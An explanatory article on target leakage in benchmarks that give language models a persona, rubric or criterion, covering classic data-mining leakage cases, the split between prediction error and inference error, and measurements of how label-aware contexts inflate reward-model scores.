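# Target leakage in evaluations of context-conditioned alignment

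## What is target leakage in a test that gives the model a context?

Target leakage is a test design flaw in which the model's input contains information about the correct answer that would be missing in real use. Researchers who predict illnesses or purchases from records have long known about the problem. It can also affect newer tests that give a language model a short text about a person and check whether the model picks or writes what that person would want. These tests measure one part of alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. A leak can make a model appear to tailor its answer to a person's wishes when it has only copied the answer from its input.

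A test may give the model a context because the better of two replies can depend on who is asking. *Whose Boat Does it Float?* (Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who asks a chatbot how to take brownies to a cake sale. One reply is short and direct, while the other also covers packaging. Most users prefer the direct reply, but a practical user may well want the packaging advice. Adding the sentence "The user is practical and plans ahead" makes the reply with packaging advice the better one. Without knowing who is asking, nobody can say which reply is better, and human raters often disagree. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) puts typical agreement between raters on two-way choices at about 65%, where coin-flipping would give 50%.

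That added sentence is a conditioning context, which is text that a model receives along with the prompt and that specifies whose preferences, role or criteria apply. The context may be a persona (a short description of a user's traits or wishes), a rubric (a list of criteria that a response should meet), an assigned role, or a record of past behavior. Personas are often partly synthetic. For *PersonaFeedback* (2025), a benchmark (a standard test) for personalization, researchers collected 20 real user profiles with details such as occupation and personality type, recombined their elements into 1,700 personas, and hand-picked 200 for the test.

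Tests with a context come in three common forms, one of which is ranking. The model receives a prompt, a context and two responses, called a preference pair. The test's makers have labeled one response as chosen and the other as rejected, but the model does not see the label. The model is often a reward model, which scores each response and passes the item if the chosen response scores higher. Pitis and colleagues built more than 20,000 such items, in which every context has a counterpart that reverses the preference, so a model that ignores the context can do no better than chance.

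In a writing test, the model writes its own response, and a human or an LLM judge (a language model that grades or compares responses) decides how well the response fits the context. The judge often works from a rubric or a reference response, which serves as the label even if there is no marked pair.

In the remaining form, the model predicts a person's choice. *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (2026) describes a simple version in which the model receives a description of a user and produces the rating the user would give. In tests of recommender systems, the label is typically the film or book that a user later liked.

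All of these scores rest on an assumption that is easy to overlook: whoever wrote the context did so without help from the label.

### What makes information illegitimate

*Leakage in Data Mining* (Kaufman, Rosset and colleagues, 2012) defines leakage as the introduction of information about the target that "should not be legitimately available to mine from," a definition that later work still cites. The target is the quantity that a model has to predict, which in a test with a conditioning context is the label.

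What counts as leakage depends on what "legitimately" means. *Medical Data Mining* (Rosset, Perlich and colleagues, 2009), which shares two authors with the 2012 paper, had already turned the word into a check on timing. A model makes its prediction at time t from data x, and the outcome y settles later, at t + Δt. The data are legitimate if they were on record by time t and nothing that happened afterwards, including the outcome, has changed them. The paper's toy example is a model that predicts illness from the number of days a person has missed at work. The model does very well but is useless, because people miss the days after they fall ill.

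Rosset and colleagues also report a real case that is close to the situation with language models, because the leak was in ordinary prose. IBM researchers wanted to predict which companies would buy IBM products, and they added text from the companies' websites to the model's input. But they only had versions of the websites from after the purchases. Companies that had bought the IBM product Websphere mentioned it on their sites, so a model could "predict" the purchase from text written after it. The researchers deleted the obvious words by hand and conceded that subtler traces might remain.

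The timing check also applies to a conditioning context, with little change. In real use, people write a profile or state a preference before the model answers, so they have not yet seen two replies to choose between. A context is legitimate if its author could have written it at that point. A good context should predict the label well, so predictive power alone does not prove a leak.

Pitis and colleagues supply some mathematics that helps to locate the damage. Let Δ(c) be the true difference in value between two responses for a user whose real context is c, and let D(c) be a model's estimate of that difference when it has the same context. In practice the model may have to work with a guessed context, c′. Its total error then obeys

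|Δ(c) − D(c′)| ≤ |Δ(c) − D(c)| + |D(c) − D(c′)|.

The term |Δ(c) − D(c)| is the prediction error, which remains even when the model has the right context. The term |D(c) − D(c′)| is the inference error, which comes from guessing the context wrongly. Pitis and colleagues then consider an extreme context that simply states which response is preferred. This reduces the prediction error to zero but not the inference error, because finding such a context for a new prompt is as hard as writing the ideal response. A test that gives the model its context measures only the prediction error. If the context leaks the target, the difficulty shifts to inferring the context, which the test doesn't measure, so the score rises without the model getting any better at helping a new user.

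### Two classic cases

The 2008 KDD Cup, a data mining competition, was about finding breast cancer in mammograms. The organizers supplied data on 1,712 patients, 118 of whom had cancer. Software had picked out 102,294 suspicious spots in the images and described each by 117 numerical features. Each patient also had an identification number, which should carry no medical information.

Perlich, Melville and colleagues (2008) plotted the data in *Breast Cancer Identification* and found that a patient's number carried a great deal of information about whether the patient had cancer. Among the 254 patients with numbers below 20,000, 36% had cancer. Among the 414 with numbers between 100,000 and 500,000, the rate was 1%. The other 1,044 patients had numbers above 4,000,000 and a rate of 1.7%. All 18 cancer patients in this group had numbers below 4,870,000, as did only three healthy patients.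 The team guessed that the organizers had merged data from different institutions, such as a screening center and a treatment hospital. The organizers later explained that they had combined data from different time periods to get more cancer cases.

The team put the number ranges into its model and won. On the main task, ranking the suspicious spots, the ranges helped modestly, raising a linear model's score in the team's internal tests from 0.0834 to 0.0882 on the competition's scale. They were decisive on the other task, which asked for the longest possible list of patients who were certainly healthy. Adding them moved the first cancer patient on the list from typically within the first 200 or so names to around the 1,100th.

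Deleting the identification numbers would not have removed the leak. Using only the healthy spots, Perlich and colleagues tried to predict from the 117 image features which range a patient's number fell into. They reached an AUC of 0.865 for the lowest range and 0.75 for the highest. (AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) The images themselves contained information about their origin, so the team concluded that every entrant had probably benefited from the leak without knowing it.

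Deletion caused an even clearer leak in a second competition that year, on hospital pneumonia. The organizers removed the pneumonia codes from patients' records, so a record left with no codes at all became a strong sign of pneumonia. Rosset and colleagues estimate that the leak alone would give an AUC of 0.84, slightly above the runner-up's 0.83.

The other classic case concerns a predictor that encodes the treatment for the disease. *Prediction of Incident Hypertension Within the Next Year* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2018) used health records from Maine to predict who would receive a first diagnosis of high blood pressure in the following year. The model was built on 823,627 patients and reached an AUC of 0.870 on a later cohort of 680,810, compared with 0.71 to 0.81 for earlier models. The paper's summary of the important predictors mentions diabetes, heart disease and mental illness.

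Chiavegatto Filho, Batista and dos Santos (2021), in *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning*, noted that five of the top six predictors in the study's appendix were widely used drugs for high blood pressure. Ye and colleagues had excluded patients with an earlier diagnosis of the condition, but they relied on diagnosis codes, so a patient who already took the drugs but had no code could stay in. Much of what the model did may therefore have been to identify people who were already ill. The critics did not rerun the model without the drugs, so it is unknown how much of the 0.870 came from this. They did test the effect of leakage on other data, predicting which COVID-19 patients would enter intensive care. One predictor was mechanical ventilation, which usually starts after admission to intensive care. Removing it lowered the AUC from 0.76 to 0.64.

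The hypertension case also shows that it isn't enough to check whether a predictor was recorded before the outcome. The prescriptions were on record before the diagnosis, but the case failed the other half of the timing check, which requires the outcome to still be open when the model makes its prediction. Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues conclude that no statistical method can identify leakage by itself, and that one has to know how each predictor came about.

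Such errors are common. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, sort them into eight types under three headings:

- Poor separation of training and test data covers four types: having no test set at all, processing both sets together, selecting features on both, and leaving duplicates across them.
- Illegitimate features form a single type, which includes any input that stands in for the outcome, such as the blood-pressure drugs.
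- A test set that does not match the scientific claim covers three types: data from the wrong period, dependence between training and test cases, and biased sampling.

Kapoor and Narayanan's 2023 survey of earlier reviews found 294 affected papers in 17 fields. The May 2024 update of their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, has 648 papers in 30 fields, drawn from 41 reviews and critiques. That total covers every type of leakage, and only seven of the 41 entries mention illegitimate features, the type that includes leaky contexts. Kapoor and Narayanan chose not to subdivide this type because whether a feature is legitimate depends on the problem and takes expert knowledge to judge. That difficulty may partly explain the low count. An illegitimate feature looks like any other column, so it is harder to spot than a missing test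 set, which a reviewer can detect by reading the methods section.

### How the answer gets into a context

Language-model tests have few patient numbers or prescriptions in them, but their makers often produce the context, the responses and the label in one process. That leaves four main routes:

- Someone writes the context from the labeled pair, as when Balepur and colleagues show a model both responses, marked chosen and rejected, and ask it for a persona that explains the preference.
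- The context and the responses share a source text, a possibility in *Long Context, Less Focus* (2026), whose makers build the correct response from a persona's full preferences and then have models pick it from a set of candidates.
- The user's history contains the target or a near copy of it, so that a model can repeat an item instead of inferring a taste, a kind of copying that *Prompt Optimization for User Simulation in Conversational Recommender Systems* (2026) lists among the main faults of simulated users.
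- A simulated user holds the answer, as in *Snippet-based Conversational Recommender System* (2024), where a model plays a customer who wants one pre-selected item, with a profile made from favorable reviews of that item and a rule against "answer leakage".

Test makers are often aware of the risk. Balepur and colleagues acknowledge that personas inferred from a test item's own responses "can leak signals", and they also run their tests with personas borrowed from similar training items. They do not allow generated personas to include exact phrases from the prompt or the responses. This rule stops plain copying but may not stop all leakage. In the pneumonia records, information about the answer remained even after the organizers had deleted every explicit mention of it.

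*Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) goes further by dividing the work among separate roles. One model writes the personas and plans the conversations, another plays the user, and three judges from three laboratories annotate what the user reveals. Each role is given only part of the material, and none is given the answer key for its own judgment. This prevents labels from leaking directly into the context, but the two could still be linked indirectly because the same model writes both the persona's preferences and the plan for revealing them.

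### Neighboring problems with similar names

The word "leakage" also covers other faults in a test. The best known is contamination, in which test items end up in a model's training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the usual ways this happens: a crawler collects the benchmark's files from the web, blog posts discuss the solutions, or developers train on similar questions, sometimes on purpose. The information is then stored in the model's weights, so a test can be contaminated even when its input doesn't reveal the answer. Using new test items addresses contamination, but a new item still has target leakage if someone wrote its context from its label. Withholding the context removes target leakage, but the model can still recall an answer it memorized in training.

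Contamination can lower scores as well as raise them. In *Benchmark Leakage Trap*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on a sample of a recommendation benchmark mixed with six times as much unrelated data, then built several recommenders on top of it. On a set of film ratings, one recommender's AUC rose from 0.723 to 0.769, while another's fell from 0.704 to 0.622. The unrelated data probably caused much of the harm, since Zhang and colleagues find that exposure to relevant data alone inflates scores. There is no comparable reason to expect a context that reveals the answer to lower a score, unless the model fails to use it.

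*Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* adds the term "knowledge leakage" for cases where a simulated person's answers depend on facts that the described person could not know. Here too, the information comes from the model's training, so it can leak even when the persona description contains none of it.

"Preference leakage" is the name most likely to cause confusion, because it sounds like a leak of the user's preferences. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses it for a bias in the judge. Developers often train a "student" model on text from a stronger model, then use that same model, or a related one, to grade the student. The judge gives the student higher scores because the student has picked up its teacher's wording and format.

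To measure the effect, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and LLaMA 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, and trained separate copies of two smaller models on each set of answers. The three teachers then judged the students against one another. For each pair of students, the preference leakage score measures how far a student's win rate under its own teacher exceeds its average win rate under both teachers, as a percentage of that average. The score is the mean of the two students' results. For example, a student that wins 60% of comparisons under its own teacher and 40% under the other has an average of 50% and an excess of 20%. Between the GPT-4o and Gemini students, the score was 23.6% for one of the smaller models and 27.9% for the other. Between the GPT-4o and LLaMA students it was close to zero (−0.1% and 1.7%), so the bias depends heavily on which models are paired.

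The fault in that experiment, which involves no user context, lies with the grader. It can inflate a score even when the model under test has received no hint of the answer. A benchmark can have both problems, for instance if one model writes the personas, trains the student and grades the results.

### How a leak adds to a score

In a made-up example, a reward model picks the chosen response in 60% of preference pairs when it is given no context, which is the no-context baseline. With clean contexts, meaning ones written without knowledge of the label, it reaches 70%. The context's real contribution is therefore 10 percentage points.

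Now suppose that 30% of the contexts in the benchmark give the answer away, and that the model gets all of those items right. On the other 70% of items it performs as before. Its score is

0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 100 = 79%.

On this benchmark, the context would appear to add 19 points over the baseline, but 9 of those points come from leakage. In general, if a share q of the contexts leaks and accuracy without leakage is a percent, the leak adds q × (100 − a) points, which here is 0.3 × 30 = 9. This formula assumes that the leaky items are otherwise as hard as the rest and that the model answers every leaky item correctly. If it got only 90% of them right, the leak would add 6 points.

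Leaks raise the scores of weak models more than those of strong ones. A reward model with a clean accuracy of 80% would score 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 100 = 86% on the same benchmark, so its true lead of 10 points over the 70% model would shrink to 7.

Working backwards from the published numbers is much harder. A score of 79% against a baseline of 60% fits the case above, but it fits others equally well. The contexts could all be clean and the model very good at using them. Clean accuracy could also be 65%, with 40% of the contexts leaking the answer. The model could even gain nothing from clean contexts, staying at 60% on those items, and still score 79% if 47.5% of the contexts gave the answer away.

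## When does a context that predicts the answer count as a leak?

A good context predicts the label, so a large gain over the no-context baseline doesn't by itself show that the contexts leak. For example, Balepur and colleagues inferred personas from labeled pairs. To check a persona, they gave it to an LLM judge with the prompt and both responses, and counted it as accurate if the judge picked the response that the persona was meant to explain. Personas from their best open model passed 91% of the time. That is a very good result for an explanation of a preference, but it also means that the judge, given the persona, can recover the label about nine times out of ten. Whether that is a fault depends on what the test is for and how the persona was made.

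### Two sources of error

What a test can measure follows from the error bound that Pitis and colleagues published in 2024, whose full version allows for several possible contexts. They start from a user's intent, meaning what the user actually wants, which the prompt describes only in part. A response y has a value u(i, y) for a user with intent i. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of choice, the probability that this user prefers y₁ to y₂ is

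σ(u(i, y₁) − u(i, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Two options of equal value each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and when the gap between their values is large, the higher-valued option is almost certain to be chosen. Only the gap matters, because adding the same amount to every value doesn't affect the choice. Grading a reward model therefore means comparing its estimate of the gap with the true gap.

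A prompt usually fits several contexts. Let p(z) be the probability that context z applies, given the prompt, and let Δ(z) be the true gap in that context. The true gap for the prompt alone is the weighted average Δ = Σ p(z)Δ(z). The model's estimates are g(z) for each probability and D(z) for each gap, so its overall estimate is D = Σ g(z)D(z). An ordinary reward model never computes g(z) explicitly, but Pitis and colleagues assume for the analysis that g(z) is implicit in its scores.

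The model's error is then

Δ − D = Σ p(z)Δ(z) − Σ g(z)D(z).

Subtracting and adding Σ p(z)D(z) changes nothing, but it allows the terms to be regrouped:

Δ − D = Σ p(z)[Δ(z) − D(z)] + Σ D(z)[p(z) − g(z)].

The absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values, so

|Δ − D| ≤ Σ p(z)|Δ(z) − D(z)| + Σ |D(z)| |p(z) − g(z)|.

The first sum is the prediction error. The second is the inference error, which gives more weight to a wrong guess about the context where the gap between the responses is large under the model. The same add-and-subtract step gives the shorter bound for one true context and one guessed context.

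A model can estimate the value of replies fairly well for each group of askers but misjudge how common each group is. Suppose, with invented numbers for the cake-sale question, that 40% of askers are practical planners, for whom the reply with packaging advice is better by 2 units of value. The other 60% are in a hurry, and for them it is worse by 1. The true average gap is 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = +0.2, which slightly favors the packaging advice. A model estimates the gaps at +1.5 and −1, which is nearly right, but puts the share of planners at only 20%. Its overall estimate is 0.2 × 1.5 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.5, so it picks the wrong reply.

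The model's total error is 0.7, of which prediction error accounts for 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 and inference error for 1.5 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.2 = 0.5. The model would still get full marks on a test where the context states which kind of person is asking, because it ranks the replies correctly for planners and for people in a hurry. Such a test doesn't measure the inference error, which is most of the total.

The bound is only an upper limit, because the two errors can partly cancel. It also applies to the size of the gap, while benchmarks usually report only whether the model ranked the two responses correctly, so a model can be far off on the gap and still pass the item.

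### The limiting case

Contexts can range from nothing at all to a statement of the preferred response. With no context, the inference error is zero because there is nothing to infer, and the whole difficulty lies in predicting preferences from the prompt. A context that states the preferred response removes the prediction error, but finding that context is as hard as writing the ideal response.

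Pitis and colleagues conjecture a smooth trade-off between these extremes. As a context fits one item more narrowly, it makes the prediction easier but becomes harder to find. A context that covers many prompts gives weaker guidance on each but needs to be found only once.

Their experiments offer some support. They tested models with three kinds of context:

- A criterion is one sentence about what matters for this prompt. For an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza, one criterion asks for verified nutritional facts and historical data.
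- A scenario describes the situation behind the prompt without stating the criterion, such as a student writing the essay for a nutrition class.
- A profile is a paragraph about a person's general tastes, and each of five profiles had to serve for the whole test set.

The accuracies below are for reward models and for general models that scored each response separately.

| Model (2024 results) | Criteria | Scenarios | Profiles (average) |
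|---|---|---|---|
| 7B reward model fine-tuned to use context | 98.5% | 96.2% | 80.3% |
| The same model before fine-tuning | 86.7% | 74.9% | 70.7% |
| Llama 3 Instruct (70B) | 92.5% | 81.1% | 79.6% |
| Llama 3 Instruct (8B) | 85.0% | 74.5% | 75.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.1% | 74.8% | 73.8% |

The fine-tuned model shows the expected trend. Without a context it scored 51.1% on the first two sets and 52.8% on the third, so even the profiles helped a great deal. A more recent result, from *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), is close to the limiting case. A judge given the rubric behind each item's label scores 97.8% to 99.1%.

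The decline from criteria to scenarios to profiles is less clear than the fine-tuned model's results alone suggest. That model was trained on criteria and scenarios but not on profiles, which probably explains part of its 16-point drop between scenarios and profiles. GPT-4 Turbo drops by one point, and the smaller Llama model does slightly better with profiles than with scenarios. The labels also have different origins. GPT-4 Turbo produced the profile labels by reading each profile and choosing a response, whereas a model wrote the scenarios after seeing which response was preferred. Every model in the table does best with criteria, but the order of scenarios and profiles is not settled.

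The five profiles also show that accuracy with a context is a poor measure of how much the context contributed. The fine-tuned model did best on a user who likes direct, factual answers, at 91.8%, but it scored 78.0% on that user's choices without any profile, a gain of about 14 points. For a user who likes storytelling and metaphor, the profile raised accuracy from 31.3% to 81.5%, a gain of about 50 points.

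### Four conditions for a legitimate context

Since a context can legitimately decide an item, a test for leakage has to look at its history. Four conditions help to sort the cases:

- The context exists before the responses do.
- It would be available in real use.
- It applies to many prompts.
- Its author did not see the label.

Availability comes most directly from the older literature. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for science based on machine learning, gives an example much like the blood-pressure drugs. A tool from the company Epic used antibiotics as an input to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. A persona has the same defect if nobody could have written it before the user chose.

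The timing and label conditions each catch cases that the other misses. A simulated shopper's profile can predate every recommendation and still come from an author who knew which item the shopper would accept. Conversely, an author who sees both responses without the label knows how they differ, and can write a context in which that difference decides which response is better.

The number of prompts a context applies to doesn't by itself determine whether it is a leak. "Include packaging advice" may apply to a single prompt and still be a proper request, while "prefers concise answers" applies broadly but could come straight from a labeled pair. Breadth does limit how much a context can leak, because a paragraph used for 1,000 prompts is too short to hold a separate answer for each.

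A test can meet all four conditions and still be unsound. If its makers wrote the chosen response from the context, the response may match the context far more closely than a good reply would match a real user's profile.

Applied to four common kinds of context, the conditions give these results:

| Context | Exists before the responses? | Available in use? | Applies to many prompts? | Author had not seen the label? |
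|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction that the user typed | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Yes |
| Profile from past choices | Yes, if it omits the test pair | For returning users | Yes | Yes, if it omits the test pair |
| Persona inferred from the test pair | No | No | Sometimes | No |
| Rubric written by the asker | Depends on when | Only where users write rubrics | Rarely | Depends on when |

A typed instruction is the easiest case. Even if it completely determines the answer, it is not a leak, because the user wrote it to get a suitable reply.

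A profile inferred from a user's past choices is derived from labels, but it is legitimate as long as those choices include neither the test item nor a near copy. Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo infer profiles from a user's choices on training prompts, then used those profiles on the test prompts. The fine-tuned model's average accuracy rose from 52.8% without a profile to 63.7% with one inferred from two choices, 69.6% from eight and 76.2% from 32. With the true profile it was 80.3%, so 32 choices gave about 85% of the gain from the true profile. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) reports that profiles a model wrote from a person's earlier ratings kept at least 70% of the useful information in those ratings and carried more of it than demographic details did. A new user has no such history, so a score that depends on these profiles applies only to people who have one.

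A persona inferred from the test pair fails on timing, availability and knowledge of the label. Balepur and colleagues mark one response as chosen and infer a persona that prefers it, then swap the marks and infer a persona that prefers the other. This helps them train models to serve uncommon tastes as well as common ones. In a test, however, the persona can match whichever response is labeled as chosen, even if it describes no real user.

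The resulting sentence may look innocent. "The user is practical and plans ahead" reads the same whether a user wrote it about themselves or a model inferred it from the pair. The difference is how the author chose the trait. Balepur and colleagues imagine someone who asks what to eat and prefers the reply "Pizza!" to "Go eat steak". That person may want a vegetarian option, enthusiasm, or just a short answer. Someone who writes a profile in advance doesn't know which traits will matter, and most won't matter for any given prompt, but an author who has seen the pair can pick the one trait that decides it. Across a benchmark, this selection makes the contexts much more informative than those real users would supply.

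A rubric written by the asker is the hardest case. If the asker writes it before seeing any responses, it is as good as a typed instruction, although few people write rubrics for a chatbot. But people often don't know their criteria in advance. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) studied nine developers as they graded a model's outputs and set criteria for judging them. Five wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and also reinterpreted existing ones. Two participants first required every extracted name to be a proper noun, then decided that most was enough.

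A strict rule on timing would exclude some of the most considered statements of what people want. The evidence for this is a small study of developers designing tests, and ordinary users may behave differently. A possible compromise is to let people refine their rubric on other outputs and freeze it before they see the test pair. This would still miss some criteria, because the developers' criteria partly depended on the particular outputs they saw.

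A reason that the user gives after choosing is even weaker evidence. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to pick the better of two AI responses and then justify their choice. In 200 cases, the justification page secretly showed the rejected response and labeled it as their selection. Participants failed to notice 91% of the time. One had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected answer as "specific and accurate", though it described Lucifer as a planet. Some justifications did match the original choice, so such reasons are not worthless. Participants were also judging unfamiliar text, and people might notice more swaps when the question is their own. But if a benchmark turns these reasons into rubrics, it relies on text that the user wrote knowing the label and that may not describe any preference they held beforehand.

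### Following a preference and inferring one

There is good reason to use tests in which the context settles the answer, because people do give AI systems explicit instructions, and a system that ignores them is badly aligned even if it guesses unstated wishes well. *PersonaFeedback* deliberately gives the model an explicit profile and tests only whether it can tailor a response to it. The paper argues that inferring a persona from conversations is a separate ability. *RewardAnything* (2025) likewise tests whether reward models apply principles stated in plain language, and argues that stating a principle is better than making a model guess it from examples.

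Such tests are not trivial, either. The 8B version of Llama 3 without instruction training scored only 67.9% on the criteria of Pitis and colleagues, while human validators agreed with the labels 97% of the time. Newer models should do much better, but a model can lack the ability to obey a clear statement. Even the limiting case is a fair test of that ability, since a model that reads "choose the reply with packaging advice" and picks the other one has failed to obey a clear statement.

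The defense supports only the claim that a model follows what someone has stated, not the claim that it can work out what they want. *POPI* (2025) separates these abilities into two functions, one that turns signals about a user into a description of their preferences and one that uses the description to write a response. A test that supplies the description measures only the second function. If the a persona is inferred from the test pair, the test is weaker evidence even that the model follows what someone has stated, because the description is unusually well aimed and real instructions may be vaguer.

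Several results suggest that inferring is the harder part. In *PersonaFeedback*, models did consistently better with the explicit profile than with no persona, but snippets retrieved from the user's past material mostly didn't help. In one example, a user from the cold northeast of China asks what to eat after skiing. The retrieved material covers a fat-loss diet and omits where the user lives, so the failure is partly due to retrieval.

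*Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li et al., 2026) varied how openly simulated users expressed the same preferences. A user might state a preference directly, mention it during a longer conversation, hint at it through a metaphor or rhetorical question, or reveal it through experiences described over several sessions. Performance fell significantly as users became less explicit. Models also had more difficulty extending a preference to a new area, for instance from cruelty-free cosmetics to eco-friendly cleaning products. The paper describes simpler tests, with short conversations and a single stated preference, as closer to instruction-following than to real personalization.

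A model can also appear to infer a preference when it has only guessed from a stereotype. In *PersonaMem-v2* (2025), where models had to pick up implicit preferences from long histories, accuracy was 48.9% when the preferences fitted common stereotypes, 41.6% when they were neutral and 33.0% when they went against stereotypes. Shortening the history from 128,000 tokens (word fragments) to 32,000 by cutting irrelevant conversations brought no significant improvement, so the models' main difficulty was apparently interpreting the signals rather than finding them.

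Giving a model a user's actual past choices does not ensure that it learns from them. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) tested reward models that receive a user's earlier preference pairs as context. The examples improved accuracy during training, so the models were using them. But reversing which response the user had chosen in selected pairs, without changing the text, changed few of the models' correct predictions. A history without target leakage can therefore still raise a score for reasons that have little to do with what the user preferred.

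## How much do scores rise when the context is written from the labeled answer?

Researchers can measure a leak directly by writing two contexts for the same test item, one with knowledge of the label and one without, and comparing the scores. Pitis and colleagues did this with human votes on chatbot answers, and knowledge of the label raised their best model's accuracy by 12.8 percentage points. Balepur and colleagues made a similar comparison for written responses and also found a rise, though something other than the leak may explain part of it.

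### The same votes, with and without the label

On the Chatbot Arena website, people put a question to two unnamed language models and vote for the better answer. Pitis and colleagues randomly sampled 1,000 single-question conversations with a clear winner. The site records which answer won but not why, so they had GPT-4 write a one-sentence criterion for each vote to serve as the context. GPT-4 did this under two conditions.

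In the first condition, GPT-4 saw the prompt and the two responses in random order. It assessed each response, decided which was better, and wrote a criterion meant to lead another judge to the same decision. The model under test received the criterion but not GPT-4's decision. In the second condition, GPT-4 also saw which response the user had voted for, and it wrote the criterion that the user had most likely applied. In both conditions, GPT-4 was told to write a specific criterion that most people would find reasonable, and not to answer any part of the prompt in it. Pitis and colleagues acknowledge that the second kind of context contains "privileged information".

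The table's last column gives each model's accuracy on a different test, the criteria set described earlier, which measures how well a model applies a stated criterion.

| Model (2024 results) | No context | Criterion written without the vote | Criterion written with the vote | Gain from the vote (points) | Accuracy on the criteria set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B reward model fine-tuned to use context | 77.2% | 78.1% | 90.9% | 12.8 | 98.5% |
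| Llama 3 Instruct (70B) | 77.8% | 78.8% | 89.2% | 10.4 | 92.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 72.0% | 77.1% | 85.8% | 8.7 | 90.1% |
| UltraRM (13B) | 77.1% | 78.7% | 85.8% | 7.1 | 87.6% |
| The 7B reward model before fine-tuning | 77.6% | 79.3% | 85.9% | 6.6 | 86.7% |
| Llama 3 Instruct (8B) | 72.7% | 76.7% | 81.8% | 5.1 | 85.0% |
| Prometheus-2 (7B) | 70.6% | 73.7% | 77.9% | 4.2 | 79.9% |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 60.6% | 69.0% | 72.3% | 3.3 | 72.6% |
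| Llama 3 (8B) | 64.2% | 68.5% | 71.4% | 2.9 | 67.9% |

Every model did better when the author of the criterion had seen the vote. On average, criteria written without the vote raised scores 3.3 points above the no-context baseline, and criteria written with it raised them another 6.8. The contrast is sharpest for the fine-tuned model. Criteria written without the vote helped it get only nine more items right out of 1,000, which could easily be chance, while criteria written with the vote cut its errors from 22.8% of items to 9.1%.

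The nine models rank in the same order in the last two columns, so the better a model is at applying a criterion, the more it gained from the vote. In the earlier made-up example, weak models gained most because every model could use the leak. Here the leaks were ordinary sentences that a model had to understand and apply, so they helped the most capable models most.

Such a leak can also change which model looks better. On these human votes, the 7B reward model scored 77.6% without a context before fine-tuning and 79.3% with criteria written without the vote. After fine-tuning, it scored slightly lower on both, at 77.2% and 78.1%. It scored higher only with criteria written from the vote, at 90.9% compared with 85.9% before fine-tuning. Pitis and colleagues take the result to show what the model can do with a high-quality context. That is a fair claim about following criteria, but the result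 does not show that the fine-tuned model would score higher if users wrote the criteria themselves.

GPT-4 had no information about the individual user, so the criteria it wrote without seeing the vote could only convey its own judgment of the two responses. The 70B Llama model without instruction training, which judged poorly by itself, gained the most from these criteria, at 8.4 points. GPT-4 Turbo gained 5.1 points, probably in part because it scored each response separately, with ties broken at random, whereas GPT-4 had compared the two side by side when writing the criteria. A context can therefore raise a score even if its author had no access to the label or to any information about the user.

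### How much of the gap is leakage?

Not all of the 12.8 points need come from leakage. Where GPT-4 disagreed with the user, its criterion pointed to the wrong response, and a criterion from the actual user might have pointed to the right one. Let S(vote) be the score with criteria written from the vote, S(guess) the score with GPT-4's guesses, and S(user) the score the model would reach if users had written their own criteria before seeing any responses. Then

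S(vote) − S(guess) = [S(vote) − S(user)] + [S(user) − S(guess)].

The first bracket is the leak, and the second is the legitimate value of asking users instead of guessing. The experiment included no user-written criteria, so the split is unknown, but the scores limit how large the leak could be. For the fine-tuned model, the leak is smaller than 12.8 points if users' own criteria work better than GPT-4's guesses. It would be 13.7 points if users' criteria were useless and left the model at its no-context score of 77.2%, and larger only if they were misleading.

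Pitis and colleagues also tried broader contexts on Reward Bench, a collection of 2,985 preference pairs in 22 subsets. They wrote the contexts by subset, so each sentence applied to many pairs. For one group of safety prompts, the sentence was "The response refuses to respond in a way that is dangerous." Writing such a sentence requires knowing which kind of response is labeled as better in that subset, and in real use prompts don't arrive sorted into subsets. Still, adding the contexts changed the nine models' scores only slightly, from a loss of 2.3 points to a gain of 3.4, as one would expect when contexts are too broad to contain individual answers.

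### Personas from the test pair or from a similar prompt

Balepur and colleagues tried three methods of getting a small model, Llama 8B, to tailor its responses to a persona: showing it five examples in its prompt, fine-tuning it on chosen responses, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favor chosen responses over rejected ones. The much larger Llama 405B inferred the personas from labeled pairs. They tested each method with and without personas.

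The test used 500 prompts each from BeaverTails, a set of advice questions on sensitive subjects, and Anthropic HHH, a set of dialogues rated for helpfulness and harmlessness. Each prompt came with either a "gold" or a "retrieved" persona. A "gold" persona was inferred from the test item's own pair of responses. A "retrieved" persona was inferred from the pair belonging to the most similar prompt in the training data.

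One test prompt asks for advice on hacking someone's identity. The gold persona describes a user who is "security-conscious and prefers practical advice on protecting themselves" to being told what not to do. This reveals that the chosen response offers advice on protection while the rejected one refuses to answer. The most similar training prompt asks for help breaking into someone's email account. Its persona describes an ethically minded user who puts legal and moral guidelines ahead of technical feasibility, and contains no direct hint about the test pair.

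The gold persona leaks information about the labeled answer despite the ban on exact phrases. Three PhD students checked a sample and found that personas written for chosen responses rarely contained text copied from the prompt or the responses.

An LLM judge, Prometheus, then compared the two versions' responses. For personalization, it judged which response better answered the prompt and fitted the persona. For quality, its input included the prompt and the responses but not the persona. It judged every pair in both orders, and a response won only if the judge picked it both times.

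A tailored response suits fewer people, so better personalization can cost some general quality. Balepur and colleagues therefore combined the two in one measure. Let p be the persona version's share of wins on personalization, leaving out ties, and q its share on quality. The measure is

ΔPQ = ½ [(p − 0.5)/0.5 + (q − 0.5)/0.5],

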